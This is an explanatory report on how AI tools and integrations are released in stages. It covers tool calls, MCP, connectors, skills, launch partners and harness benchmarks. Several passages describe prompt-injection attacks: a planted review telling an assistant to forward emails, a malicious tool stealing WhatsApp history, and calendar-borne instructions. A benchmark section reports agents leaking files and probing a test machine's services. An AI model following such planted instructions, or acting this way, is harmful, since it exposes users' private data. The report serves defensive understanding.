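# Staged Release of AI Tools and Integrations: First-Party Tools, Launch Partners and Open Registries

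## How AI models use outside tools, and how such features are released

In a staged release, a developer opens a new feature to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue, change or stop. AI developers often do this when they connect a model to outside software. At first, the connection may work only with the developer's own tools, with those of a few chosen companies, or for a limited number of users. Everyone else gets access weeks or months later. An open registry takes the opposite approach and lets outside developers publish tools without prior review.

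A tool is software that a model can call to fetch information or take an action, such as a browser or a booking service. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can only produce output such as text. Without tools, the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, the model's output can trigger the email directly, so a mistake in that output can trigger one too. This is one reason developers are careful about how they release such features.

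### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant that has a booking tool for a table for four on Friday at seven. The application puts a description of the tool into the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes each reply. The description contains a name (say, "book_table"), a sentence or two in ordinary language about what the tool does, and a schema listing the details the tool needs: restaurant, date, time and number of people. The model does not get the tool's code. *How tool use works*, published by Anthropic, explains that the company's Claude models receive only the schema and the tool's result.

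The model now writes a call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the details filled in. This doesn't book the table yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the model's tools, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It checks whether the user has allowed this tool. Because a booking has consequences, it may also show the user the details and wait for confirmation. Then it sends the call to the booking company's computers.

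The booking service confirms the table and returns a reference number. The harness adds this result to the context as text, and the model reads it with the rest of the context. The model may then write a reply to the user or another call, perhaps to add the dinner to a calendar. If the restaurant is full, the service returns an error message, also as text, and the model can try booking for half past seven instead. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer that contains no call.

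Most tool traffic on Anthropic's platform goes to tools that customers wrote for their own applications and run themselves. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and it may run several searches before the customer's application receives anything.

### MCP, connectors and skills

A developer could write custom code to connect an AI assistant to one booking service, but the service would need different code for every other assistant. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that connecting M applications to N tools could require up to M × N separate integrations, so ten assistants and a hundred tools could require a thousand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets application and tool developers write to one common format instead.

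Under MCP, the booking company runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. The assistant sends the server a "tools/list" request and gets back each tool's name, description and schema. To make the booking, it sends "tools/call" with the details. The current specification for this exchange, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards is weaker than "MUST". It leaves the design of the confirmation screen to each application.

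A server's developer can also attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that it can destroy something. A harness might then skip the confirmation when the model searches for free tables but require it when the model cancels a reservation. By default, the specification treats a tool without hints as potentially destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a tool labelled read-only can still delete a user's files, so applications must not rely on hints from untrusted servers.

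Anthropic calls an MCP server linked to Claude a "connector"; OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls the equivalent an app. Claude users can pick a connector from Anthropic's directory, which lists tools the company has screened, or add what Anthropic calls a custom connector by entering a server's web address themselves. Both kinds use the same underlying technology. According to Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors*, the directory has more than 300 connectors from outside developers, and millions of people use them daily.

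A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, usually with tools. A company might write a skill for client dinners that tells the agent to check dietary needs, prefer a quiet room and stay within a budget. The agent would still need a booking tool to reserve the table. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December.

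Skills load in stages to save space in the context. According to Li and colleagues, the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full instructions when a request seems to match, and opens any further files if the instructions point to them. When a skill includes a script, the agent runs it, and only the output enters the context, not the code. OpenAI now uses the word "plugin" for a package that can combine skills with app integrations.

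### Prompt injection

Everything the booking tool returns ends up in the same context as the user's request. Suppose it returns customer reviews along with the available tables, and one review contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. If the model follows the instruction and also has an email tool, it may write the call that sends the emails, even though the booking company is honest and its software works.

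In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content a model reads to make it act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, in which fake emails trick people into giving up passwords. In one of its examples, an apartment listing contains text that gets the assistant to recommend that apartment whatever the user asked for. In another, an incoming email leads an assistant that is answering the user's mail to send the user's bank statements to the attacker.

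Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy is not available for language models. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it firmly separates instructions from data. Developers lower the risk by training models to ignore planted instructions and running filters to catch them, but he doubts that anyone will remove it completely. He advises designers to limit what the system can do when the model is fooled.

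### Who supplies the tool

The booking tool could come from three kinds of supplier. It is a first-party tool if the model's developer builds and runs it. It is a partner integration if an outside company runs it and the developer chose that company and worked with it before launch. It is a third-party tool if a programmer with no special arrangement puts a booking server online. OpenAI's first plugins for ChatGPT, announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), drew on all three.

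The distinction determines what the model's developer can know and fix. Anthropic can read the code of its own web search and change it quickly. With someone else's server, it depends on testing, what the owner discloses and the owner's willingness to fix problems. Companies do not always draw the line in the same place, however. In describing its directory, Anthropic divides connectors into its own and those of "third-party developers", a term that covers both partners and developers with no partnership.

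### The stages of a release

A feature usually starts with internal use by the developer's own staff. A research preview follows, in which a limited group uses an unfinished version and the developer studies the results. A beta is closer to finished and normally open to more users. At general availability, every eligible customer can use the feature, and the developer supports it as a finished product. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* describes previews as likely to change significantly and betas as stable enough for regular use, and warns that some features never move to a later stage. Outside AI, the payments company Stripe describes generally available features as complete, open to anyone with an account, and not expected to change in ways that would break customers' own programs.

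In practice, launches can skip stages. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that Cowork, an agent for office work, opened as a research preview on 12 January 2026 to Max plan subscribers with a Mac. Pro subscribers got it four days later, and it became generally available on 9 April with no beta in between. Four days leaves little time to study a preview, so wider access is not in itself evidence that anyone weighed the results before expanding it.

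Companies also use the labels loosely. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a "research preview" of its Claude Duet app to everyone on its Pro and Max plans. Six months earlier Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had used almost the same label in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) for a model open only to organisations on an allow-list. The meaning of "beta" varies just as much. Claude for Excel was in beta for all Max, Team and Enterprise users in November 2025, whereas the 2026 beta of Salesforce in Claude admitted only organisations that Salesforce approved. GitHub (2024) found its own list of labels unwieldy enough to merge "alpha" and "private beta" into "private preview". A label is therefore weak evidence of how many people can use a feature or how closely anyone monitors them.

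Developers stage access to models as well as to product features, though their reasons can be quite different. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to eleven outside organisations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that an attacker could use the same skill. Anthropic also staged access internally. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff reviewed an early version for 24 hours before opening it to widespread internal use. A developer staging a booking feature mostly wants to learn whether it works and whether outsiders can trick it, whereas Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview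 because of what customers might do with a model that worked very well. Anthropic still restricts access in this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations only, while the general public gets the same underlying model, with added safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic called the first eleven organisations "launch partners", a term that for tools means companies whose integrations are available on the first day of a new feature.

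### Five kinds of fault

A tool can be malicious. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one that offered a "Fact of the Day" but could steal a user's entire WhatsApp history. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the attack worked through the tool's description, which enters the model's context before the tool is called.

Other tools are built in good faith but contain mistakes. mcp-remote, a widely used program for connecting to MCP servers, had a flaw that let a hostile server run commands on a connecting user's computer. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists the case among the known weaknesses of MCP software. Mistakes can also be less dramatic, such as a booking tool that confuses the day with the month.

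A well-made tool that contains no malicious code can still pass hostile content to the model, as with the planted restaurant review. *MCPThreatHive* cites a 2025 attack through the MCP server for GitHub, in which crafted text in a code repository could get an agent to leak private data. Such a server is meant to fetch text from repositories, so an inspector who checked it only for malicious code could miss the danger.

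Tools can also change after approval. If a published tool starts to offer something different or connect somewhere else but keeps its name, the change is called silent drift. For example, a booking tool might start to require passport numbers. MCP servers can notify applications when their list of tools changes, but according to *MCP-38* (2026), the protocol gives applications no way to verify that a tool is still the one the user first authorised. Skills have the same problem. Li and colleagues note that a user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its contents, so anyone who later edits the skill inherits the approval. Most edits are presumably routine updates, which makes bad ones harder to notice.

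The remaining fault is a harmful combination of tools that are each harmless alone. Researchers demonstrated it with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. An attacker wrote instructions into the description of a calendar event, the model read them through the calendar server, and the code tool let it act on them. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The case also involves hostile content, but the instructions could have done far less without the code tool. Model Context Protocol concludes that the risk lies in the whole session, not in any one server. Users assemble these sessions themselves, often with tools from several suppliers, after each supplier has finished its testing.

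## Tools built together with the model

A developer has the most control over a session when it built the tools being used. It can leave dangerous functions out of a tool and train the model on the exact format of the tool's calls. It can also record every call from both the model's side and the tool's side, and change either one when something fails. Some of these advantages mainly make the tool work better rather than make it safer.

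### The limits of OpenAI's first tools

OpenAI itself hosted two of its March 2023 ChatGPT plugins and restricted both heavily. One was a text-based web browser that could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, and not the POST requests usually needed to submit a form. The model could therefore look up a restaurant's opening hours but could not book a table, post a comment or pay for something through an ordinary form, even if text planted on a web page got it to try.

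OpenAI acknowledged that this limit reduced the risks without eliminating them. The browser still passed the text of web pages to the model, including any planted instructions. A web address can also carry information, so a manipulated model could in principle leak part of a conversation by requesting a page. Because of the limit, ChatGPT could use the browser to find a flight but not to book it. Transactions had to go through plugins from outside companies, which offered only the operations their owners had listed.

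The other tool, the code interpreter, took Python programs that the model wrote and ran them in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A firewall blocked internet access. Each chat had its own session with temporary disk space and a time limit. Without the firewall, a faulty or manipulated program could have attacked other computers or uploaded a spreadsheet the user had shared. The firewall removed one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send information out.

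The lack of a live connection also kept useful information out. A user could upload sales figures and ask for a chart, but the program could not fetch today's exchange rates to convert them. OpenAI accepted this as "the right initial tradeoff". The uses that had stood out in its first user studies were mathematics, data analysis and file conversion, which often need no such connection.

OpenAI lifted the browser's limit sooner than the interpreter's. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced a model that operates the buttons, menus and text fields of ordinary websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes a later agent that has such a browser and a terminal for typing commands to a computer, though the terminal's network access is still limited. In January 2026, ChatGPT's Python sandbox still blocked general internet access, according to experiments described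 in Willison's *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment* (2026). By then, programs could install software packages through controlled intermediaries, and a separate function could download files from selected public addresses. The rules were hard for users to follow. When ChatGPT became able to run Python in its Canvas editor, Willison noted that code there could call outside services, whereas the code interpreter could not.

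### Records and repairs

When a customer's application runs a tool, Anthropic sees the model's call and the result, but not what the tool did in between. Suppose a booking tool confuses the day with the month. The model asks for a table on 4 December and the tool confirms it, but the booking company's database records the reservation for 12 April. Anthropic would see nothing wrong, because the error appears in neither the call nor the result. Anthropic runs its own web search tool, so it could trace a fault there through every step.

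Usage can also show that people are bringing a tool tasks that suit another tool better. OpenAI found that many requests to Operator, its browsing agent, were better suited to deep research, its product for multi-step research and long reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* gives this as a reason for combining the two. A company that supplied only the browser might have noticed the same pattern but could not have merged its product with OpenAI's.

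A call can fail because of the tool, its description or the model, and a developer that owns all three can fix whichever is easiest to change. Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists a May 2026 version of the code execution tool whose description now includes the time limit for each run, presumably so that the model can plan for it. Anthropic also has one version of its text editor for Claude 4 and later models and another for earlier ones. Most of its tools have names that include a date, and older versions stay available, so an application keeps using the version its programmers chose until they change the name.

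Outside developers can usually fix only their own side of an integration. Warp, whose terminal application includes coding agents, renamed its tools to match the names that OpenAI's Codex models had learned in training. When Warp found that OpenAI's software mishandled certain file edits, however, it had to report the bug to OpenAI rather than fix it.

### Training a model inside its tools

A model can often use an unfamiliar tool from a description in its context. Developers can also train it to use the tool through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks with a working copy of the tool and a grader scores the results. To fix a software bug, for example, the model might read several files, edit one and run the program's tests. If the tests pass, the training process adjusts the model to make similar sequences of calls more likely. The model can learn the tool's names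 and arguments this way, as well as how to continue after an error message.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its computer-using agent to operate the same graphical interfaces that people use. An OpenAI engineer quoted in Willison (2026) writes that the models for Codex, the company's coding agent, are "trained in the presence of the harness", and that OpenAI in turn shapes the harness around how the model plans, calls tools and recovers from failure. Willison had not seen anyone inside the company acknowledge this before.

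The file-editing tool apply_patch is one example. To change a program, the model writes a diff, which marks the lines to remove and the lines to add, and the harness carries out the edit. A model could also express the same change in other ways, such as by giving an old phrase and its replacement. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends the company's exact version of apply_patch because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". The guide says MCP tools and other custom tools can also work, but need more tuning and experimentation.

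OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) reports that offering apply_patch as a named, built-in tool cut the tool's failure rate by 35%. OpenAI does not describe the test. The figure comes from comparing two ways of presenting the tool to a model, so it does not measure the effect of training.

Anthropic uses the term "trained-in" for the formats of five tools: memory, terminal commands, text editing, computer control and browser control. It says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact formats, so Claude calls the tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with a custom tool for the same job. Anthropic gives no figures for this. Customers run the five tools in their own applications, so a company can use a format Claude was trained on without handing the work to Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic neither controls what the tool can reach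 nor sees how it runs.

### How much familiarity matters

Outsiders can compare open models before and after this training, but not Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI release only the finished models. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested several open models in four coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, with one attempt per problem. The table gives the percentage solved by two base models and by versions that other developers had trained further on recorded work in the OpenHands harness.

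| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, after | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Most of the training carried over, though unevenly. The Nebius model gained 24.5 percentage points in OpenHands but only 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego did worse in OpenCode than before training because it now wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, and most of its attempts there contained no usable call. The size of the advantage in OpenHands is less certain, since three of the four OpenHands scores are previously published figures and the team ran the rest itself.

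Harnesses differ in many ways at once, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the tool format. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, changed only the format. They rewrote one set of tools in 31 other ways, all allowing the same actions, and gave models the same 2,748 tasks with each version. For example, a tool for changing an order could stay separate, become one option inside a much larger tool, or turn into a series of calls that open a transaction, enter the details and confirm them.

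Most models coped well when the researchers removed descriptions, reordered arguments or added prefixes to tool names. But merging all the tools in a field into one lowered the nine open models' scores by a median of 19 points, and several earlier models failed almost completely when one action took several dependent calls. Newer models were more robust, although even the scores of GPT-6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, varied by 32 points across equivalent versions of the tools.

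Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, and it mostly learned the formats it practised. Training on the original format raised its success on that format from 77% to 82%, but only from 7% to 13% on a version in which it first had to look up the available functions. When the researchers trained it on a mixture that included this second version, its success on that version reached 75%.

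The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning on the original format alone did not lower the score on any of the other versions tested. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded examples, lowered the score on one version from 66% to 40%. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned models became increasingly dependent on familiar tool names as training went on, while models trained by reinforcement learning held up better. The further-trained models in the table had all learned from recorded runs, so their results may overstate the problem for laboratories that rely more on reinforcement learning.

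Tests of the laboratories' own harnesses are harder to interpret. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from an independent harness to one built by its developer, xAI. Some of that gain may come from better engineering that would help any model. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 98 scientific tasks in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. All four models came from companies that built neither harness, so large differences can arise without co-development.

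In another comparison, *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash two hours to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's tax records. The model scored about 0.5 out of 1 in each of two independent harnesses and zero in both Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same task perfectly in Claude Code and scored 0.9986 in one of the independent harnesses. Salapa attributes DeepSeek's zeros partly to tools and default settings that assume the laboratory's own model. However, the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes stable performance across harnesses on two coding benchmarks and credits the variety of tool formats in the model's training data. Salapa's result is weak evidence against this claim of stability because it comes from a single task and very few runs.

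Other researchers have found only small effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the choice among three independent harnesses, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The harness affected token use much more. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved problem in one harness as in another. But the test included no laboratory's own harness, where co-development should matter most. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models and found that agreement varied by benchmark, with scores from 0.15 to 0.85 (higher means more agreement).

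Developers can also fit the harness to the model without changing the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) did this automatically for software security tasks. A harness built for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 points, while one built for another model raised it by 24.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's rate by 12.2. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) is more encouraging for outside developers, because a harness refined with GPT-5.4 also improved models from three other families by 5 to 10 points. Much of a good harness is evidently useful to any model, though some parts suit only one.

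### Safer, or only more capable?

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compared laboratories' harnesses with OpenClaw, an independent one, on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Without added instructions, GPT-5.4 completed 30% of ordinary tasks in Codex but only 1% in OpenClaw. Once the researchers supplied guides to the services and general rules of conduct, the laboratories' harnesses were within six percentage points of OpenClaw. Much of the laboratories' initial lead evidently came from information anyone could have provided.

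The first-party tools had no comparable lead in safety. On 24 tasks designed to tempt agents into harmful acts, such as leaking confidential files, Claude Code and Codex were within three points of OpenClaw when the agents had full instructions. Google's Gemini CLI did worse. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model acted unsafely in 33% of runs in Gemini CLI and 23% in OpenClaw. The researchers traced the gap to Gemini CLI's fail-open design, which lets an action proceed when a safety check is inconclusive. By default, OpenClaw blocked all but six shell commands.

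A model may be less hesitant in a familiar harness. GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in OpenClaw after the simulated service warned that authentication was off, but it continued in Codex after the same warning. It also made 1,471 calls probing the test computer's local services in Codex, compared with 25 in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, making 377 such calls in OpenClaw and none in Claude Code. These results don't support a general rule that models behave more safely in a familiar harness.

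This makes sense given how tools fail. Training on a tool's format should prevent some accidental errors, such as a wrong date in a booking, and a laboratory is unlikely to publish a malicious tool of its own. But a web page can contain planted instructions no matter who built the browser, and training a model to complete forms also makes it better at completing the ones an attacker chooses. A limit like the one OpenAI imposed in 2023 is a more reliable protection against these attacks because it works even when the model is fooled. Laboratories can also train a model to resist attacks in a particular tool, as Anthropic did with its browser extension, but this takes more work than teaching the model to use the tool.

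Co-development also leaves the developer to review its own work. The people who design a tool may test it with the same assumptions that led to its flaws, and they may have a launch date to meet. Outsiders can help, and OpenAI included external collaborators in its 2023 testing. The testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received, but OpenAI still decided what to do about those findings. Independent review is easier when the code is public. ClawsBench could examine Gemini CLI's source code to explain its unsafe actions, but it treated Claude Code and Codex as black boxes. First-party tools have had serious security failures despite their developers' testing.

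Building tools together with the model also risks fitting it too closely to one environment. OpenAI (2025) advised developers to give GPT-5-Codex only a terminal and apply_patch, and not to ask it for introductory progress messages, because such requests made it stop before finishing. An outside developer whose application normally asks for updates could easily mistake the early stopping for a broken model.

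### Outside tools and common formats

This puts outside tools at a disadvantage. A booking company may write a good tool and still get worse results than a laboratory's equivalent, because the model was trained with the laboratory's tool. The booking company's customers can't easily tell whether the poor results come from the tool itself or from a format unfamiliar to the model. The laboratories' advice to use their formats is sound engineering, but it also gives developers a reason to build around one company's models.

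One reply is that open formats such as MCP narrow the gap. If every tool uses the same protocol, a laboratory can train its model on thousands of them, and outside developers benefit from that training. *Claw-Eval* (2026) offers some support. It gave 14 models from several companies the same tools in the same format, without adjustments for any model, and 96.7% of calls passed the format's checks. Three models from companies other than Anthropic had fewer rejected calls than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measures only whether the models could follow the format, since an accepted call can still be the wrong one.

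The differences between harnesses also seem to have shrunk as models improved. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published coding results for the same models in different harnesses. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The survey also found that scores reported by model developers were still 2–4% above the best open-source results. It attributed this lead to prompts, answer selection and extra computing power, which outsiders could in principle copy.

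But MCP standardises only the way applications list and call tools. Each server's developer still decides what to name the tools, how many to offer and whether a booking takes one call or four. Liu and colleagues found that the grouping of tools and the number of steps caused the largest losses, and two MCP servers can differ completely in both. Broader training does not necessarily solve this either. In Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, whose developers trained it on several formats, scored about 51% in both Claude Code and OpenHands, but only 26% in OpenCode and 16% in mini-swe-agent.

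A developer who can't train the model can still recover part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues added one sentence explaining how to look up the available functions, Qwen3-4B's success on that version rose from 7% to 52% without any training. They also found that about a hundred realistic requests were enough to rank versions of a tool fairly well for a given model. A booking company could run such a test before choosing a design, but would have to repeat it for each assistant it wanted to support.

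## Who the launch partners are and why they go first

A booking company can avoid much of this guesswork if the assistant's developer works with it before launch. A launch partner can usually ask the developer's engineers for help, and it reaches users before other companies can publish anything. The developer gets well-known names for the announcement and a supplier it knows and can hold to account, which makes the launch somewhat safer. OpenAI has run several launches this way since 2023, and in most of them it is hard to tell how much the choice of partners was for safety and how much for publicity.

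### What a known company adds

Suppose OpenAI wants to add restaurant bookings to ChatGPT and can choose between OpenTable, a large reservation service, and a programmer it knows only by a username. OpenTable is a registered company that customers can sue and regulators can fine. Its main business depends on its reservation system, so its staff are likely to notice and fix failures, and OpenAI has someone to call if bookings have the wrong date. If OpenTable misused ChatGPT users' data, it would risk losing far more than one integration, whereas the programmer could delete the server and come back under another name.

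A launch partner offers assurance because its business existed before the integration and would suffer if the integration went wrong. Contact details don't offer the same assurance. OpenAI's 2023 plugin format had fields for a contact email and a link to legal information, but anyone could fill them in.

A short list of partners also limits how much the developer has to test. Tools that are harmless alone can be harmful together, and seven integrations can form only 21 pairs, while 300 can form 44,850. But even a short list can cover many actions. One of OpenAI's first plugin makers was Zapier, which connects other companies' software, so approving it covered far more possible actions than approving a restaurant service.

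Choosing reputable companies as launch partners works best against malicious tools. It probably also reduces careless mistakes and makes it more likely that someone will warn the developer before a tool changes. It does little against prompt injection, because travellers' reviews on Expedia or sellers' listings on the property site Zillow can contain planted instructions, as the restaurant review could.

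### Commercial reasons for the same choice

The same companies would be attractive partners even if safety were no concern. Someone who tries a new feature by asking for a hotel is more likely to come back if they get a full list with photographs and current prices than if they get an error message. Well-known companies also bring publicity. OpenAI demonstrated the Coursera, Canva and Zillow apps live at its developer conference in October 2025, according to VentureBeat.

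Partners can also report problems while the software is still easy to change. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) credits feedback from early partners with helping to shape the Apps SDK, the kit of code and documentation that developers use to build apps. Such feedback can make a product safer and more convenient. It also means that small developers who arrive later work with a design shaped partly by large consumer companies.

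Early access also helps OpenAI bargain with reluctant companies by giving them a reason to take part. OpenAI can offer a huge audience, but it needs the partner's stock, prices and customer accounts, which a large company can refuse to provide. Amazon blocked AI apps such as ChatGPT from its product data until early 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*.

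These motives favour different limits. A developer worried about attacks has good reason to restrict the number of users, because any flaw then affects fewer people. A developer that mainly wants publicity would rather restrict the number of companies and show their integrations to as many users as possible. OpenAI restricted both in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it was mostly restricting the number of companies.

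### OpenAI's partners since 2023

The twelve outside companies that made the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 were Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. Most of them were in travel, dining, shopping or office software.

OpenAI opened the plugins to a small group of users, starting with subscribers to its paid Plus plan, and invited more developers from a waiting list. Besides the fraudulent emails, its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI said it was using these findings "to inform our decision to gradually deploy access". It also wanted to study how people used plugins in practice. The announcement did not include detailed test results or say what OpenAI would have to observe before admitting the next group, so outsiders could not check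 how much the findings influenced the pace of the release.

The twelve companies had only a short head start over other invited developers, since OpenAI began admitting people from the waiting list on the same day. Their main advantage was that their plugins already existed.

OpenAI used partners differently with Operator, its browsing agent. It released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan, and named DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline, StubHub, Thumbtack and Uber among the companies it was working with. These partners were a source of advice and examples, but Operator clicked through ordinary websites, so it could also use the sites of companies that had no agreement with OpenAI.

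On 6 October 2025, OpenAI launched apps from seven pilot partners: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. This time the apps were available to all logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI told developers that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users. Other developers could build apps and test them privately from the first day, but could not yet publish them. Eleven more partners, including Uber, Target and OpenTable, were due later in the year.

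| Launch | Outside companies at the start | First users | How other companies could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, March 2023 | 12 | A small group, starting with Plus subscribers | Invitation from a waiting list |
| Operator, January 2025 | At least 7 named | Pro subscribers in the United States | No need to join, because Operator used ordinary websites |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Etsy and its US sellers | Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States | Application to OpenAI |
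| Apps, October 2025 | 7 | All logged-in users outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Submission from 17 December 2025 |

A flaw in one of the seven apps could have reached people in most of the world on the first day, so the safety of this launch depended mainly on the quality of the partners and of OpenAI's work with them. OpenAI may have had good reason to admit so many users in 2025, after more than two years of experience with outside tools.

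OpenAI also tends to return to companies it knows. At least four of the twelve plugin makers reappeared in later launches. Expedia was among the seven app pilots, Instacart and OpenTable worked with OpenAI on Operator, and Shopify joined its shopping project. This is sensible for safety because a company's past conduct is evidence of how it will behave, but newcomers then have a harder time building a record of their own.

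OpenAI opened app submissions and a searchable app directory on 17 December 2025, more than ten weeks after the pilot partners launched. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) said that the first approved apps would appear gradually in the new year, so the seven pilot partners had about three months before those apps arrived. ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by the end of March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026).

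At its September 2026 conference, OpenAI let developers build what it calls native experiences inside ChatGPT, which by then had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). An integration can now have its own sidebar entry, or a panel in which the user works while talking to the assistant. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) lists Adobe among the companies that can offer software this way. OpenAI's directory now lists the integrations as plugins, the name OpenAI used in 2023.

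Chosen partners still go first when OpenAI adds a product, even with an open directory. ChatGPT for Sales launched in November 2026 with more than 30 new or expanded partner plugins, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps*. The connected services included Salesforce and HubSpot. A company that missed one launch can therefore fall behind again at the next.

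### Instant Checkout, from launch to retreat

A week before the apps, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. This feature needed much closer cooperation with outside companies. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol behind it, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe and several merchants.

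When a user asked for a gift for someone who loves ceramics, ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If the seller supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, address and payment. ChatGPT then sent the details to the seller in the protocol's format. The seller accepted or declined the order, took payment through its usual provider, shipped the item and handled any return. ChatGPT passed information between the user and the seller but did not sell the item itself.

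The design allowed only a few actions and made them easy to check. A customer could buy only one item at a time and had to confirm each step. The payment token, a coded substitute for the card details, worked only for a specific amount and merchant. In principle, a token for a $30 vase could not be used to pay another shop or a larger bill, even if someone had manipulated the model.

Stripe contributed its payment system and its many existing customers. A merchant that already used Stripe could accept these payments by adding as little as one line of code, according to OpenAI, and merchants with other payment providers could join without switching. OpenAI also published the protocol for anyone to use, including its competitors. In *How OpenAI and Stripe’s latest move could blow up online shopping*, Goldman (2025) reports that Michelle Fradin, who led the product at OpenAI, said the main goal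 of doing so was to make adoption easy for merchants and developers, even if rivals benefited.

Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, went first with its US sellers. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops, were "coming soon". OpenAI also planned to let shoppers buy several items at once and to expand to other regions. Walmart announced its own arrangement in October and eventually offered about 200,000 products through the feature.

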